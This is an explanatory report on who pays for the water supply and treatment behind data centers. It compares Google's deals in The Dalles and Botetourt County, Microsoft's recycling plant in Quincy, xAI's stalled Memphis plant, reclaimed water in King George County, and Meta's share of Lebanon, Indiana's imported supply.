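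Ehrlich's article originally gave the expected rise in rates as 7 percent by 2036, which OPB later corrected to 99 percent. The mistake is easy to make because the city's water quality report, City of The Dalles (2025), says that water revenue needs to rise by 7.3 percent in 2025, "with additional rate increases likely in the future." In the rate study, if industrial growth is low, revenue rises by 7.3 percent every year for 13 years and then by 3 percent a year. Ten increases of 7.3 percent compound to 102 percent, close to OPB's corrected figure, and thirteen multiply the original rate by 2.5.

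The consultants modeled how the monthly household bill, then $55.30, would change with and without $3 million a year from Google's tax agreement.

| Google money for water | Industrial growth | Bill in 2026 | Bill in 2031 | Bill in 2041 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $3 million a year | High | $58.20 | $75.40 | $125.20 |
| $3 million a year | Low | $59.30 | $84.40 | $151.00 |
| None | High | $68.00 | $91.40 | $145.00 |
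| None | Low | $70.50 | $103.60 | $173.80 |

Google's money therefore makes a real difference, especially at first. Without it, water revenue would have to rise by 23 to 27.5 percent in the first year. Over 20 years, $3 million a year adds up to $60 million, which fits Ehrlich's estimate that revenue from Google should cover almost a quarter of the plan. But the council decides whether to spend the money on water or on other services. In October 2025, Mayor Richard Mays told Columbia Gorge News that the city was using Google's payments rather than substantially raising rates, but the city's own projections show household bills more than doubling even with those payments.

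The table also has figures that favor Google. Bills in 2041 are about 17 percent lower when industrial growth is high, because the city can spread its system's fixed costs over more gallons. But both growth cases use the same approach to financing, so the saving would shrink if the added demand required more construction.

It is harder to determine how much of the plan is for Google. City officials argue that they would have to replace old pipes and a failing treatment plant even if nobody built another data center, and the age of the system supports their argument. But to update the connection charges, the consultants had to separate the cost of growth from the cost of renewal. They attributed 46 percent of a $225.5 million project list, or about $104 million, to growth. These figures exclude the dam expansion. Most of the growth in demand is commercial and industrial. Columbia Community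 Connection reports that the city expects such use to rise from 2.6 million gallons a day in 2024 to 5.7 million in 2044, while household use barely changes.

Connection charges are supposed to recover the cost of growth, but the consultants expected their new charges to raise only about $150,000 more per year. A large new factory or data center could bring in far more. The proposed industrial charge is $12.94 for each gallon of demand on the customer's highest day, so a company that needs 1 million gallons that day would owe about $13 million. Basing the fee on peak demand would keep the city from undercharging customers whose peak use is far above their average. The Dalles had no such charge in 2021, when it negotiated with Google.

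The city's planned storage tank shows how section 12 may work in practice. The tank would hold 4.5 million gallons, cost $19.7 million and stand next to Google's new data centers. Google has already donated two 1.2-million-gallon tanks and land for a future one, but the area is still short of storage. The new tank would serve much of the city, including downtown, so it would be unfair to charge Google the whole cost. But to the extent that the data centers cause the shortage, section 12 appears to prevent the city from asking Google to build more. Section 8 doesn't exempt Google from this cost because the tank isn't one of the donated works, so the company will contribute through its rates.

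Those rates are lower per gallon than what households pay. The commercial price was $3.61 per thousand gallons, while a household using 8,000 gallons a month paid $6.91 per thousand. At the commercial price, Google's 2024 use would have cost about $1.6 million, roughly a quarter of the city's water revenue for a third of its water. Some difference is reasonable, because it costs more to serve thousands of small connections than a few large ones. But the consultants found that households were paying too much, covering 49 percent of the system's cost when their fair share was 46 percent. By 2031, their fair share would fall to 39 percent if industrial growth was low. Section 8 of the agreement had committed the city to begin a rate study within a year, which helped bring about the review that now points to higher rates for industry.

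### The reservoir, the river and the aquifer

The dispute over the city's reservoir is about future supply as well as cost. The Dalles wants to raise Crow Creek Dam to expand the reservoir from 900 to about 3,000 acre-feet. (An acre-foot is about 326,000 gallons.) The city needs 150 acres of the Mount Hood National Forest to do this. As of May 2026, a bill to transfer the land to the city had passed the House and was in a Senate committee.

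Mays told Ehrlich that Google was "really not a factor in this at all" and that the city had planned the expansion without it. The records support the second claim. The city has planned to enlarge the reservoir since 1991, 15 years before Google's first data center opened. According to the minutes of the City of The Dalles' *City Council Meeting* (2026), Dave Anderson, by then retired, told the council in January that the project needs no new water rights and would help the city cope with a shrinking snowpack. Warmer winters bring less snow and faster runoff, so the city must catch more of its water early in the year. Columbia Gorge News also gives declining snowpack as the reason for the project.

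The first claim is harder to accept. The city's 2006 plan considered a reservoir of 1,970 acre-feet, and the current proposal is 52 percent larger. In 2020 city staff told the US Forest Service that the existing reservoir would be sufficient for at least another 10 years. That is consistent with a plan to raise the dam around 2040, but a year later, studies that Google paid for showed that the city would need more water if all the available land was developed. The 2024 water plan also allows for an unnamed industrial customer that would use about 1 MGD. Anderson says this customer isn't Google. If he is right, the city is preparing for a second user almost as large as Google was in 2024. The idea of a larger reservoir clearly predates Google, but industrial demand is now one of the main reasons the city would need it.

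Environmental groups object mainly because of the Dog River, which supplies much of the reservoir's water. The river feeds the Hood River and then the Columbia, and its cold water helps threatened salmon and steelhead survive the summer. The Confederated Tribes of Warm Springs wrote to the Forest Service in 2016 that the city was leaving the river's upper reaches entirely dry. The city has since replaced its old wooden pipeline with one that can carry twice as much. From August to November it must leave at least 0.5 cubic feet per second in the river, which is generally too little for these fish. McCabe replies that springs and tributaries refill the river below the city's intake. With a larger reservoir, the city could take more water from the river in wet months and less in dry ones, so the effect on fish depends on when the city fills it. A federal environmental review would normally examine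 this effect, but the land transfer would remove the need for one.

Groundwater levels in the aquifer began to recover after the smelter closed in 2000. Anderson told the council in 2021 that users could withdraw 5,500 acre-feet a year without causing a decline, and they were then taking about 1,800. If the city used the rights it received from Google at their full rate all year, it would pump about 4,300 acre-feet more, and total withdrawals would exceed the limit by about 600. Anderson said that Google's request was well below the limit, and the city has no plan on record to pump that much. Owning the rights also lets the city decide how much to pump under them, which it couldn't do if Google had kept them. Residents who rely on private wells outside the city have less protection. One of them, Vance Ellett, asked the council what would happen if his pump ran dry. The agreement gives him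 no claim, because only the city and the company can enforce it.

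## Who pays for plants that recycle cooling water?

In Quincy, Washington, Microsoft financed a plant that cleans the water draining from the company's cooling system and sends it back, and it pays the city to operate the plant. In The Dalles, Google paid for new water infrastructure, but the city took on the cost of running it. EPA's *Water Reuse Case Study*, written by the World Bank, gives the fullest account of the Quincy deal and describes the plant as it was in 2022 and early 2023.

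### Why Quincy needed a separate plant

Quincy has about 8,100 residents and gets less than 8 inches of rain a year. Its five wells reach as deep as 1,000 feet into basalt, and the city pumps about 2.1 billion gallons a year, as much as a typical city of 30,000 would use. Before the plant opened, food processors used 57 percent of this water, homes and other businesses 33 percent, and data centers 10 percent.

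The water the data centers sent back caused more trouble. Quincy's groundwater is rich in calcium, magnesium and silica, and so was the used cooling water that Microsoft drained into the city sewer after four or five cycles. The municipal wastewater plant couldn't remove the dissolved minerals, and the city used some of its treated water to refill a shallow aquifer that people may eventually drink from. From 2007 the city's own tests consistently found more dissolved solids than the state guideline of 500 milligrams per liter. In summer the minerals formed a crust on the basins where the water soaks into the ground. The city charged the data centers a fee for the additional maintenance, but the minerals remained in the water.

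Washington's Department of Ecology pressed the city to fix the problem and gave it time to build separate treatment. Pat Haley, the city administrator, told the trade publication Data Center Dynamics that Microsoft was "the big dog" and at first thought it could do mostly what it wanted, until "regulation finally slowed things down." The state's limit gave the small city leverage over Microsoft, because the company needed somewhere to send its blowdown.

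### How the plant cleans the water

The Quincy Water Reuse Utility opened on June 30, 2021, after more than 10 years of planning, construction and testing. It has 10 treatment systems joined by over 30 miles of pipe.

The blowdown first goes to a softening plant, where operators add limewater to turn much of the dissolved calcium and magnesium into solids they can remove. It then passes through an ultrafiltration membrane, which catches small particles but lets dissolved salts through. Some of the water goes straight to a blending tank. The rest goes through a second softening stage and then reverse osmosis, where pumps force it through a much tighter membrane that holds back most of the remaining minerals, including silica. A tank stores this purer water for about eight hours, which gives operators time to repair the equipment without interrupting the supply.

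Operators adjust the blend of the two streams during the day to keep the water's electrical conductivity, which rises with its salt content, around 300–350 microsiemens. Blending saves money because only part of the water needs reverse osmosis, which uses a lot of energy and leaves some of the water behind as brine. The brine evaporates in lined ponds, and the city expects to clear out the solids every two or three years.

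Much of the cooling water evaporates before it can reach the recycling plant, so the system needs regular topping up. Most of the added water comes from an irrigation canal that carries Columbia River water, which has fewer minerals than the groundwater and needs little treatment. The canal serves mainly farmers, but the federal government had set aside some of its water for cities and industry. Not all of Quincy's officials knew this when they started planning. According to EPA's case study, the city would have designed the system differently if this source had been an option 20 years earlier.

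### What Microsoft pays

The agreement between Microsoft and Quincy runs for 30 years. The city owns and operates the plant. Microsoft financed all $31 million of the capital and related costs and covers all operating costs through a monthly fee. The rates are adjusted regularly, which protects the city if energy, chemicals or brine disposal become more expensive. Microsoft also paid the consultants who advised the city, according to Data Center Dynamics. This gave Quincy expertise it might not have been able to afford, but from advisers paid by the other side in the negotiations.

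The case study describes the initial investment as a "multiple-revenue bond between Quincy and Microsoft," which leaves it unclear who bought the bond. Utilities repay revenue bonds from service income instead of taxes. If Microsoft bought the bond, its fees are repaying a debt owed to itself, and the city has little at stake. If outside investors hold it and Microsoft stops paying, they could seek repayment from the utility's other income, depending on which revenues the city pledged.

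The $31 million also doesn't cover the plant's full value, because the second softening stage and the reverse osmosis equipment already belonged to the city's industrial wastewater system. Microsoft had contributed to that system in an earlier deal. The company owned a plant that removed minerals from drinking water before it entered the cooling system, and leased the plant to the city for $10 a year. The city agreed to operate and maintain it, with an option to buy it after 30 years. Data Center Dynamics reported that the city planned to convert the leased plant for reuse, with a capacity of 400,000 gallons a day at first and 2.5–3 million later.

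The $10 rent was a formality. In return for the lease, Microsoft got a discounted water rate and no longer had to run the plant. The city avoided a large construction bill, but whether it saved money overall depends on the size of the discount, which neither side announced. The later agreement is easier to judge because it assigns the operating costs directly to Microsoft.

Recycled water isn't cheap. If the plant recycles 138 million gallons a year for 30 years, the $31 million comes to about $7.50 per thousand gallons, excluding interest and operating costs. The Dalles charged its commercial customers $3.61 per thousand gallons for drinking water. The Quincy plant also handles canal water, though, and including that lowers its figure to about $2.60. Microsoft probably didn't do this to lower its water bill. The plant also gave it a way to dispose of its blowdown, and softer water that does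 less damage to its cooling equipment.

### How much groundwater the plant saves

The case study lists 138 million gallons a year saved by recycling and another 260 million gallons a year of canal water. Microsoft's *Partnering with the City of Quincy to open Washington’s first industrial water* gives a single estimate of 380 million gallons of drinking water saved, citing Bob Davis, a project manager at Worley, the engineering firm that oversaw construction.

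The two figures in the case study add up to 398 million gallons, so Microsoft's estimate probably includes both. Another statement by Davis supports this. In The Spokesman-Review's *Quincy debuts industrial wastewater reuse systems*, he said that reuse and top-up water together would replace enough water for about 5,000 residents that year. Microsoft equates 380 million gallons with 5,450 people, or about 70,000 gallons each, so 5,000 people would use about 350 million. If this reading is right, only about a third of the saving comes from recycling and the rest from switching to the canal. Microsoft's page doesn't mention the canal, so a reader could easily conclude that all of the saving comes from recycling.

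The estimate that the plant saves 380 million gallons of well water must compare it with what a larger Microsoft campus would have used without it, because the data centers were using less than that before. They used about 10 percent of the city's 2.1 billion gallons, or 210 million. Davis put their share at 10–15 percent of 2.2 billion, which is at most 330 million.

The water also may not all stay in the ground. EPA's case study lists both a better-preserved aquifer and room for new food processors among the benefits, but the city can't both leave the same water in the aquifer and sell it to a food processor. Haley told Data Center Dynamics that Quincy was reaching the limit of its drinking-water rights and wanted the data centers' 10 percent for other customers. That is a good reason to build the plant, but the main result may be growth rather than a better-preserved aquifer.

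Well water still makes up about 5 percent of the top-up supply over a year. The share can rise suddenly, as it did during a hot, dry period in 2021, when the irrigation district shut off the pumps that brought canal water to the system. The plant could switch to the city's wells because its designers had built it to treat mineral-rich groundwater. A plant for canal water alone would have been simpler but would have left the data center without a backup.

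The wells are therefore Microsoft's insurance, and the company is most likely to need them when everyone else in Quincy is using the most water. If the 260 million gallons from the canal arrive over six months, they average 1.4 MGD, about a quarter of what the city pumps on an average day. The city has to keep that much well capacity available or risk a shortage. The case study describes Microsoft's monthly fee as payment for treatment, with no mention of a charge for this reserve. (Shortage rules in other dry regions come later.)

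### Why other data centers had not connected

Quincy's council passed an ordinance that requires the other data centers to connect to the plant eventually, but none had as of 2022. The plant is on the west side of the city, and the city engineer told The Spokesman-Review that the pipes to Sabey's data centers alone would cost $20 million. That is nearly two-thirds of what Microsoft paid for the new plant. The plant would also need a costly expansion, so the data centers on the east side were still cooling with drinking water.

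A company that joins must pay for its pipes, any upgrades its wastewater requires, and a share of the original construction and operating costs. These terms are fair to Microsoft, which took the risk of building first, and they protect the city's other customers. But they give a data center little reason to join quickly while it can still buy well water. Haley said some of the companies don't use water for cooling at all.

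The usefulness of a recycling plant also depends on how the data center is cooled. Microsoft says it cools its data centers with outside air and, when that isn't enough, uses water to cool the air, as a household swamp cooler does. The company says this water has to be of drinking quality because employees breathe the air. Recycled blowdown is better suited to cooling towers, which keep the water out of the indoor air. An operator that changes its cooling design could therefore end up with a recycling plant it can't fully use.

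### xAI's unfinished plant in Memphis

In Memphis, Tennessee, Elon Musk's AI company xAI promised to build a much larger plant for its Colossus data center. It would further clean the city's treated sewage so that industry could use it for cooling. Memphis takes its drinking water from the Memphis Sand Aquifer. The city and local environmental groups had wanted a recycling plant for about a decade but had no money for it.

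The plant would take up to 13.5 MGD from the city's T.E. Maxson wastewater plant and turn it into up to 13 MGD of cooling water, according to the Tennessee Department of Environment and Conservation's *Public Hearing for SOP-24025* (2025). Bacteria would remove more of the organic matter and nutrients before the water passed through membranes. The treatment differs from Quincy's because city sewage and blowdown carry different contaminants.

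xAI agreed to pay for construction, which Daily Memphian's *‘This is what progress looks like,’ xAI breaks ground on water recycling* (2025) put at more than $80 million. Doug McGowen, who runs the local utility, Memphis Light, Gas and Water (MLGW), later said that he had given the company an estimate of $200 million in their first conversation. Wittenberg and Willson (2026), in *XAI sidelines major water reuse project as IPO looms*, quote him as saying that the price "shouldn't have surprised anyone." For 13 MGD, the two estimates come to about $6 million and $15 million per MGD. The cheapest project in Han and colleagues' sample was also a wastewater recycling plant at $6 million per MGD. If it was this one, their lowest figure is a company's estimate for a plant that nobody has finished.

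#### Who would own and run it

The city won't own the plant. Public works director Scott Morgan told the council in 2026 that Memphis doesn't have the capacity to own or operate it, the Memphis Flyer reported, and the city's chief legal officer said that xAI was always going to do both. Council member JB Smiley remembered hearing that the company would eventually hand the plant over to the city. His memory may have had some basis, since Hardiman and Surrett raised the possibility of a sale in an early report, *XAI to build greywater plant, could one day sell it to Memphis*. The city would have to pay for the plant in a sale, however.

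The state permit belongs to CTC Property LLC, which state officials describe as legally separate from the data center, according to Memphis Flyer. The permit conditions in the Tennessee Department of Environment and Conservation's *Fact Sheet on Water Quality State Operating Permit SOP-24025* (2025) include a contract with the city for the treated sewage and agreements with the customers. The fact sheet gives no prices, so it doesn't show what the city would earn from the sewage or what other customers would pay. According to *Non-Potable Reuse of Municipal Wastewater in Lieu of Discharge* (2025), a conference abstract, xAI would provide the recycled water and send the plant's own wastewater back to the city for treatment.

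Private ownership benefits Memphis because xAI bears the risk if the plant's cost rises from $80 million to $200 million. But xAI also decides whether to build it. The city's main protection is a buyback right in the $820,000 sale of 13 acres for the plant. WREG, a local television station, reported that the city could buy the land back for $1 if xAI didn't make significant progress. Wittenberg and Willson found that this right applies only if construction hasn't begun. The sale closed in mid-May 2026, and xAI has a year from then to start substantial construction. If it started and then stopped, it could presumably keep the land. Losing the land might not matter much to xAI, since one of its managers had told the council that the company could build on land it already owned.

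#### Where the project stands

xAI broke ground in October 2025 and planned to finish by the end of 2026, but it stopped work in April. Musk wrote that the company first needed to finish its second Memphis data center. The company had already spent tens of millions of dollars, according to the mayor's office, which also said that the city couldn't require a private project with no public incentives to go ahead. SpaceX, which had bought xAI in February, was preparing to sell shares to the public, and some critics suspected that it wanted to cut spending. McGowen's remarks point to the cost of the plant itself. The company gave no reason beyond its other priorities.

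In June, Mayor Paul Young announced that the company would resume construction by the end of March 2027. Johnson (2026) reported in *Public Urges Written Confirmation on Wastewater Treatment Facility* that residents asked for that commitment in writing. The company also needed a new design team because the original engineers had left the project, according to Wastewater Digest's *xAI commits to restarting Memphis wastewater recycling project in 2027*. The company followed with a letter in September. On November 20, city officials confirmed that work would resume in January, according to Daily Memphian's *After delays, officials confirm construction of SpaceXSI’s wastewater-treatment plant will resume*, which uses the company's current name. As of early December 2026, Memphis still has no working plant.

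Meanwhile, the data center is cooling with drinking water. It bought more than 25 million gallons from MLGW in March, about 0.8 MGD. The company has requested up to 3.7 MGD for its two Memphis sites, and MLGW says the second won't draw from the recycling plant. A steel mill that had planned to use the recycled water has withdrawn, leaving a Tennessee Valley Authority power station as the only other announced customer. Engineers had estimated that the plant would reduce pumping from the aquifer by about 9 percent, but their estimate included the steel mill.

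Microsoft had to solve a waste problem in Quincy, and a state regulator backed the city. Local officials asked xAI to build a plant but didn't make it a condition of supplying drinking water, so xAI can keep buying that water even if it never builds one.

### Free reclaimed water in King George County

Officials in King George County, Virginia, are trying to settle the water terms before a data center campus arrives. Under a draft memorandum from the local water and sewer utility (King George County Service Authority, 2026), the developer, Dahlgren Innovation Hub, could buy up to 100,000 gallons of drinking water a day at the rates similar customers pay, but couldn't use it for cooling. If the developer wants more water, it could build a pipe from the Dahlgren wastewater plant and use all the reclaimed water available there.

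Under the February 2 memorandum, the developer would pay for the pipe, land rights, permits and any changes to the wastewater plant. It would also reimburse the authority for maintaining the pipe, on terms to be set in a later contract. The memorandum isn't binding until both sides sign that contract, and the developer could still choose a cooling system that doesn't need the reclaimed water.

The water itself would be free, at least for now. Dan Hamilton, the authority's general manager, said in News on the Neck's *GM* that the authority has no rate for reclaimed water, that there was no market for it, and that it would otherwise be discharged into the Potomac River. A reporter asked how there could be no market when the authority was negotiating with a large potential user, and the county replied that interest from data centers had led it to research possible rates. Under the planned contract,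 the developer would pay whatever rate applies when it connects, so the authority could still charge for the water if it adopts a rate by then.

Giving away water that would otherwise flow into a river may be a reasonable trade for a developer's investment in pipes and treatment. It also keeps a campus from using drinking water on the hottest days. But Hamilton was wrong to say, in his reassurance about the drinking water, that 100,000 gallons a day was about one-tenth of 1 percent of the Dahlgren system's capacity. The true share must be much larger, because his figure implies a capacity of 100 million gallons a day, a tenth of what New York City delivers.

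The draft also limits what the authority could do with the reclaimed water later. Other businesses could use the developer's pipes only if both sides agreed. Each business would pay a fee based on its share of the pipes' capacity, and the whole fee would go to the developer. This is a normal way to repay a company that builds first, like the connection fees in Quincy. But because the developer would have access to all the plant's reclaimed water, the authority might have none left to sell if a market emerged.

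## Who pays when the utility needs more water than it has?

Reclaimed water helps only where enough sewage or used cooling water flows nearby. Elsewhere, a large campus may need more drinking water than the utility's reservoirs and wells can reliably provide. Companies usually pay for the pipes, pumps and tanks that bring water to their sites. But new regional supply, such as a wellfield or a long pipeline from another river, can cost far more, and the public may pay for it. A company can therefore keep a promise to pay for all its own infrastructure without paying for the new supply.

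### Botetourt County's replacement source

In June 2025 officials in Botetourt County, Virginia, announced that Google had bought 312 acres in a local industrial park. Google bought the land through a subsidiary, Helio Capital, which plans up to three data centers there, according to WSLS, a Roanoke television station. The Western Virginia Water Authority, the local public utility, serves the city of Roanoke and the counties of Roanoke, Franklin and Botetourt. It will at first supply the site from Carvins Cove, its largest reservoir.

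The Authority's board approved two contracts that September, one with Helio and one with Botetourt County. In its news release, the Western Virginia Water Authority (2025) described Google's infrastructure as "solely at the company's expense" and said the county would pay for most of the search for new regional water sources.

#### What Google pays for

The Western Virginia Water Authority and Helio signed their *Utility Services Funding Agreement* on October 14, 2025. It reserves up to 2 MGD of water and 0.57 MGD of sewer capacity for the first phase, "Day 1." Even that is more than the Authority could deliver to the site with its existing infrastructure or under its long-range plans. A later phase, "Day N," could bring the total to 8 MGD of water. The Authority released these volumes only after a court order, according to *Google’s Botetourt data center campus may use 8M gallons of water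 daily* (JoJack, 2026).

Helio pays $1,661,170 for three studies and the design of a section of water main. The studies cover the works needed for the first 2 MGD, possible new water sources for the region, and the condition of the reservoir and treatment plant at Carvins Cove. Helio then has to pay for everything needed to deliver the first 2 MGD, including pump stations, tanks, permits and land rights, and for security worth at least the full construction cost. The Authority takes ownership of the works when they are finished. A second contract, which the two sides had yet to negotiate, will set the details, including how they split the extra cost if the Authority builds more than Google needs.

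Helio also owes the Authority's standard connection charges, which depend on the size of its water meter. As in The Dalles, these charges may not reflect the cost of the capacity Helio reserves.

The 2 MGD is a limit, and the data centers' average use could be much lower. Cardinal News (2026), a nonprofit news site in Virginia, multiplied it by 365 to get 730 million gallons a year, which would rank eighth among Google's sites worldwide. But that ranking compares a reservation in Botetourt with actual use elsewhere. If peak-day use is 4.5 times the daily average, as Han and colleagues assume, a site that needs 2 MGD on its hottest day would use about 160 million gallons a year. In February 2026, county officials similarly compared the reservation to booking a venue big enough for the largest crowd. They hadn't given an average by press time, according to the Fincastle Herald's *Water Authority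 records shed new light* (2026).

#### Why the county pays for the new source

The possible expansion to 8 MGD creates the need for new supply. Carvins Cove can reliably supply 18 MGD in dry periods (its safe yield), according to Cardinal News' *When the Roanoke Valley needs more water* (2026), a column about a 2010 regional study. Google could take up to 44 percent of that yield on a peak day. Eight MGD is about 30 times what the Authority's largest current customer, a Coca-Cola bottling plant, uses.

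A resolution in the Western Virginia Water Authority's *Special Board Meeting Agenda* (2025) states that the later phases "will limit the water supply available" to the member localities and impair development that depends on water. It adds that the county recognizes the need for new sources.

The Western Virginia Water Authority's *Draft proposed data center in Botetourt Center at Greenfield* states that existing sources can supply the region, "including this potential project." A 2010 study expected the valley to run out of water in 2060, but households have since installed more efficient appliances and the utility has replaced leaky pipes. Columnist Dwayne Yancey now puts the date at perhaps 2100. The Authority may therefore have enough water for Google today, but only by using spare water that other customers would need later.

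Some of them could be affected sooner. According to the county's contract with the Western Virginia Water Authority, an area along U.S. Route 220 will have limited water supply capacity once the first phase is in service, before any expansion.

The county's contract addresses the larger shortage by having Google get its additional water from the existing system and a new source replace that water for everyone else. Helio would be responsible for the works that deliver the additional water to its site, but the contracts treat the replacement source as a separate regional project, and the county has agreed to pay for most of it. If Helio expands, its contract requires additional connection charges and another construction agreement. Helio's only specific promise about Carvins Cove itself is to improve the docks and piers there.

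The county's share falls as the project gets more expensive. The county pays all of the first $100 million, 75 percent of the next $75 million, 50 percent of the next $50 million and 25 percent of the next $75 million. The Authority pays the rest, including everything above $300 million. The Roanoke Rambler's *Water Authority Prepares Key Vote on Potential Data Center*, based on a draft of the contract, reported that public bodies could commit as much as $300 million. At that cost, the county would pay its maximum of $200 million and the Authority would pay $100 million.

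The 2010 study's estimates, and older ones it cited, give an idea of what these terms could mean. Yancey adjusted them for inflation. Each option would pump water to Carvins Cove, where the treatment plant can treat 28 million gallons a day, 10 million more than the reservoir can reliably supply. The valley could therefore bring in more water without first building another plant.

| Source of additional water | Estimated cost | County's share | Authority's share |
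|---|---|---|---|
| Spring Hollow Reservoir, refilled from the Roanoke River | $19 million | $19 million | None |
| Smith Mountain Lake, low estimate | $167 million | $150 million | $17 million |
| James River | $198 million | $168 million | $30 million |
| Smith Mountain Lake, high estimate | $259 million | $190 million | $69 million |
| Hypothetical project | $400 million | $200 million | $200 million |

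These estimates are old, and construction costs may have risen faster than general inflation. The cheapest option is also the least certain, because the Roanoke River runs low in droughts, when the region would most need its water, and a second customer may want the same reservoir. In September 2026 officials confirmed that a potential data center at Wood Haven, in Roanoke County, would use Spring Hollow water (Verrelli, 2026, *Wood Haven project in Roanoke County confirmed as potential data center*). The James River and Smith Mountain Lake have more water, but permits would be harder to get. Taking water from the James would move it between river basins, and a power company uses the lake to generate electricity.

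The table also shows that the Authority would bear most of the risk of a cost overrun past $225 million. The county would pay the whole cost of a cheap project, but the Authority would pay at least 75 cents of every dollar above that threshold. The Authority's money comes mainly from its customers, most of whom live outside Botetourt County and wouldn't share in the county's tax revenue from the data center. Botetourt residents on the public water system could pay twice, through county taxes and their water bills.

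The county's $200 million maximum rises over time. Starting five years after signing, the thresholds increase each year by 4 percent or the prime rate, a benchmark for bank lending, whichever is higher. Ten increases of 4 percent would raise the county's maximum to $296 million, and ten of 7 percent would raise it to $393 million. The county's percentage share stays the same if construction costs rise at the same rate as the thresholds, and grows if they rise more slowly.

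#### What the deposits buy

The county starts paying long before anyone builds a new source. It owes $1 million within 90 days of signing, $4 million in stages as Google builds the first phase, and $3 million more in stages if Google expands. From 2028 it also deposits $500,000 a year until the expansion enters service or Google gives up its option to expand. The Authority adds $250,000 a year. These deposits pay for studies, permits, land and design and count toward the county's share of the total cost, but they don't reserve any of the new water for the county.

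Once the expansion is in service, the county's annual deposit rises to $1 million and continues until the new source is ready, so Google could be using its additional water for years before the region has a replacement. But the Authority doesn't have to meet Google's preferred schedule if doing so would materially impair its ability to supply other customers. It can also end Helio's contract if the cost of the expansion is prohibitive and Helio refuses to pay it.

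The county cannot back out as easily. If it misses a payment or challenges the contract, the Authority may restrict the water capacity available in the county, as far as the law allows, and Botetourt's residents and businesses would bear the consequences. The contract describes the deposits as payments for services and, at most, a moral obligation of the county, but the Authority can still ask a court to enforce them.

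Botetourt County may have accepted these terms because it had one vote on the Authority's board and needed to offer the other localities something. Roanoke and Roanoke County hold six of the eight seats, and in June 2025 they asked Botetourt for a share of the project's tax revenue. Botetourt says a new water supply answers their concerns.

#### Whether Google will reimburse the county

In July 2025, Botetourt County administrator Garry Larrowe wrote to Roanoke's mayor about the county's plan for its next water supply, saying "BoCo is on the hook for a lot of cash." In September he told The Roanoke Rambler that Google "has not agreed in writing to pay a share" of a new source. He added that developers must build the works that connect them to the system or pay their share, which can include the cost of new supply. The county has since considered a formal policy on such shares, according to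 WSLS's *Botetourt County weighs policy to make Google fund water/sewer upgrades* (2026).

The contract that Helio signed a month after Larrowe's email contains no promise to pay for the water source itself, although a later agreement could add one. The county's contract provides for that possibility by putting any money from Google into the same fund as the county's deposits.

In March 2026 Google said it would take "full responsibility for the infrastructure we require," in a statement posted by the Western Virginia Water Authority. That promise may or may not cover the replacement source, depending on what "require" means. Google's expansion would create the need for the source, but under the swap its data centers would draw on Carvins Cove. If Google reads its promise narrowly, the county could have to pay up to $200 million, or more after the thresholds rise.

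The county expects tax revenue from the data centers to make the investment worthwhile. The minimum Google has promised, $1 million a year, is far less than the roughly $11.6 million a year it would cost to borrow $200 million for 30 years at 4 percent. Tax payments could be much larger than the minimum, but the county has committed to the water project without a guarantee that they will be.

Google received a permit to begin grading the site by early September 2026, according to Verrelli (2026) in *Roanoke Valley Field Notes*. The search for new water is still at an early stage. The Western Virginia Water Authority presented preliminary results of its supply study at an open house in August. In November it briefed Roanoke's city council on the work, which is well ahead of the normal schedule, according to Adams (2026) in *Ahead of schedule, the Western Virginia Water Authority evaluates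 its supplies*. The next legally required update isn't due until 2029. One option is to cool the data centers with treated wastewater, which could reduce the region's need for new drinking water.

### Lebanon's imported water

In Lebanon, Indiana, new water goes to new customers, which should make it easier to charge them for it. Lebanon Utilities, the city's water provider, has enough water for existing users and projects already allocated supply, according to the Indiana State Revolving Fund's *Environmental Assessment and Finding of No Significant Impact* (2026), but it needs more for growth. Most of that growth is in an industrial district of about 9,500 acres, where Meta is building its data center campus and the drug company Eli Lilly is building a $9 billion factory.

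Lebanon Utilities looked at closer sources first. More wells in Lebanon would probably add only 1–2 MGD. A wellfield in neighboring Clinton County could supply 3–5 MGD but would take four to eight years. A reservoir on Sugar Creek would take 20–25 years. Pumping from an aquifer beside the Wabash River would take 5–10 years. The assessment rejects this last option for failing to meet both the city's needs and schedule, but the river carries an average of 2 billion gallons a day, so the schedule was probably the stronger objection.

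The city chose instead to import up to 25 MGD from Citizens Energy Group, the public water utility in Indianapolis. Citizens will lay 52 miles of mains, expand two treatment plants, and draw on several reservoirs, the White River and groundwater, according to *Indiana Advances $560M Water Supply Plan for Mega Projects Despite Objections* in the construction trade magazine ENR. Lebanon is due to receive up to 2 MGD by 2027, 10 MGD by 2028 and the full 25 MGD by 2031. Getting water this quickly adds to the cost, since a town that could wait for a nearer source might not need 52 miles of pipe.

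#### Who repays the loans

The state revolving fund is financing the $560 million project with loans that must be repaid. The loans are spread across at least two utilities. Citizens is building the regional mains and plant upgrades, and Lebanon Utilities plans to borrow separately for a $71.7 million project to connect its own network to the new supply. That project includes two storage tanks, a booster station and nearly 10 miles of 30-inch pipe.

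Citizens will sell the water to Lebanon Utilities under a wholesale agreement, and Lebanon Utilities will resell it to Meta and other customers. Normally, the wholesale price would repay Citizens' loans, and Lebanon's retail rates would cover both the wholesale price and the city's own loan. Meta would then contribute through its bills, like the other customers. If the wholesale price were too low, customers in Indianapolis could have to make up the difference.

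According to the state's assessment for the $71.7 million loan, monthly user rates "may need to be analyzed" to see whether they must rise. The wording may be routine, but it indicates that the money will come from higher rates if Lebanon's existing revenue isn't enough. The assessment doesn't make Meta or any other company responsible for the loan.

Citizens argues that a regional system keeps water affordable, including in Indianapolis. That could be true only if the new customers cover the cost of serving them. Of the 24 members of the Indianapolis city-county council, 21 signed a letter raising concerns about the project's environmental effects and lack of transparency. Kerwin Olson, who runs the consumer group Citizens Action Coalition, estimates that the state is spending $1 billion of taxpayers' money on the industrial district. That figure covers more than the water supply and shouldn't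 be added to the loans.

#### What the full cost would be for Meta

Meta has promised to pay the full cost of its service, but that cost depends on how the utility calculates it. Meta's 8 MGD is 32 percent of the imported supply, so its proportional share of the $560 million would be about $179 million. Its share of the $350 million wastewater expansion would be about $93 million, based on its 4 MGD of the district's planned 15 MGD of treatment. The total would be roughly $270 million, before interest and the cost of local pipes.

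If the utility charged only by the gallon, Meta could contribute much less. Suppose other customers reserve the remaining 17 MGD and use half of it on average, or 8.5 MGD. If Meta uses the 4 MGD average listed in its contract, it would buy 32 percent of the water, and its bills would cover about the right share of the cost. But Han and colleagues expect Meta to average at most 1.27 MGD. At that level, it would buy 13 percent of the water and cover only $73 million of the $560 million. Other customers would have to pay the remaining $106 million of Meta's share. A contract that overstates average use can therefore make per-gallon rates look fairer than they will be.

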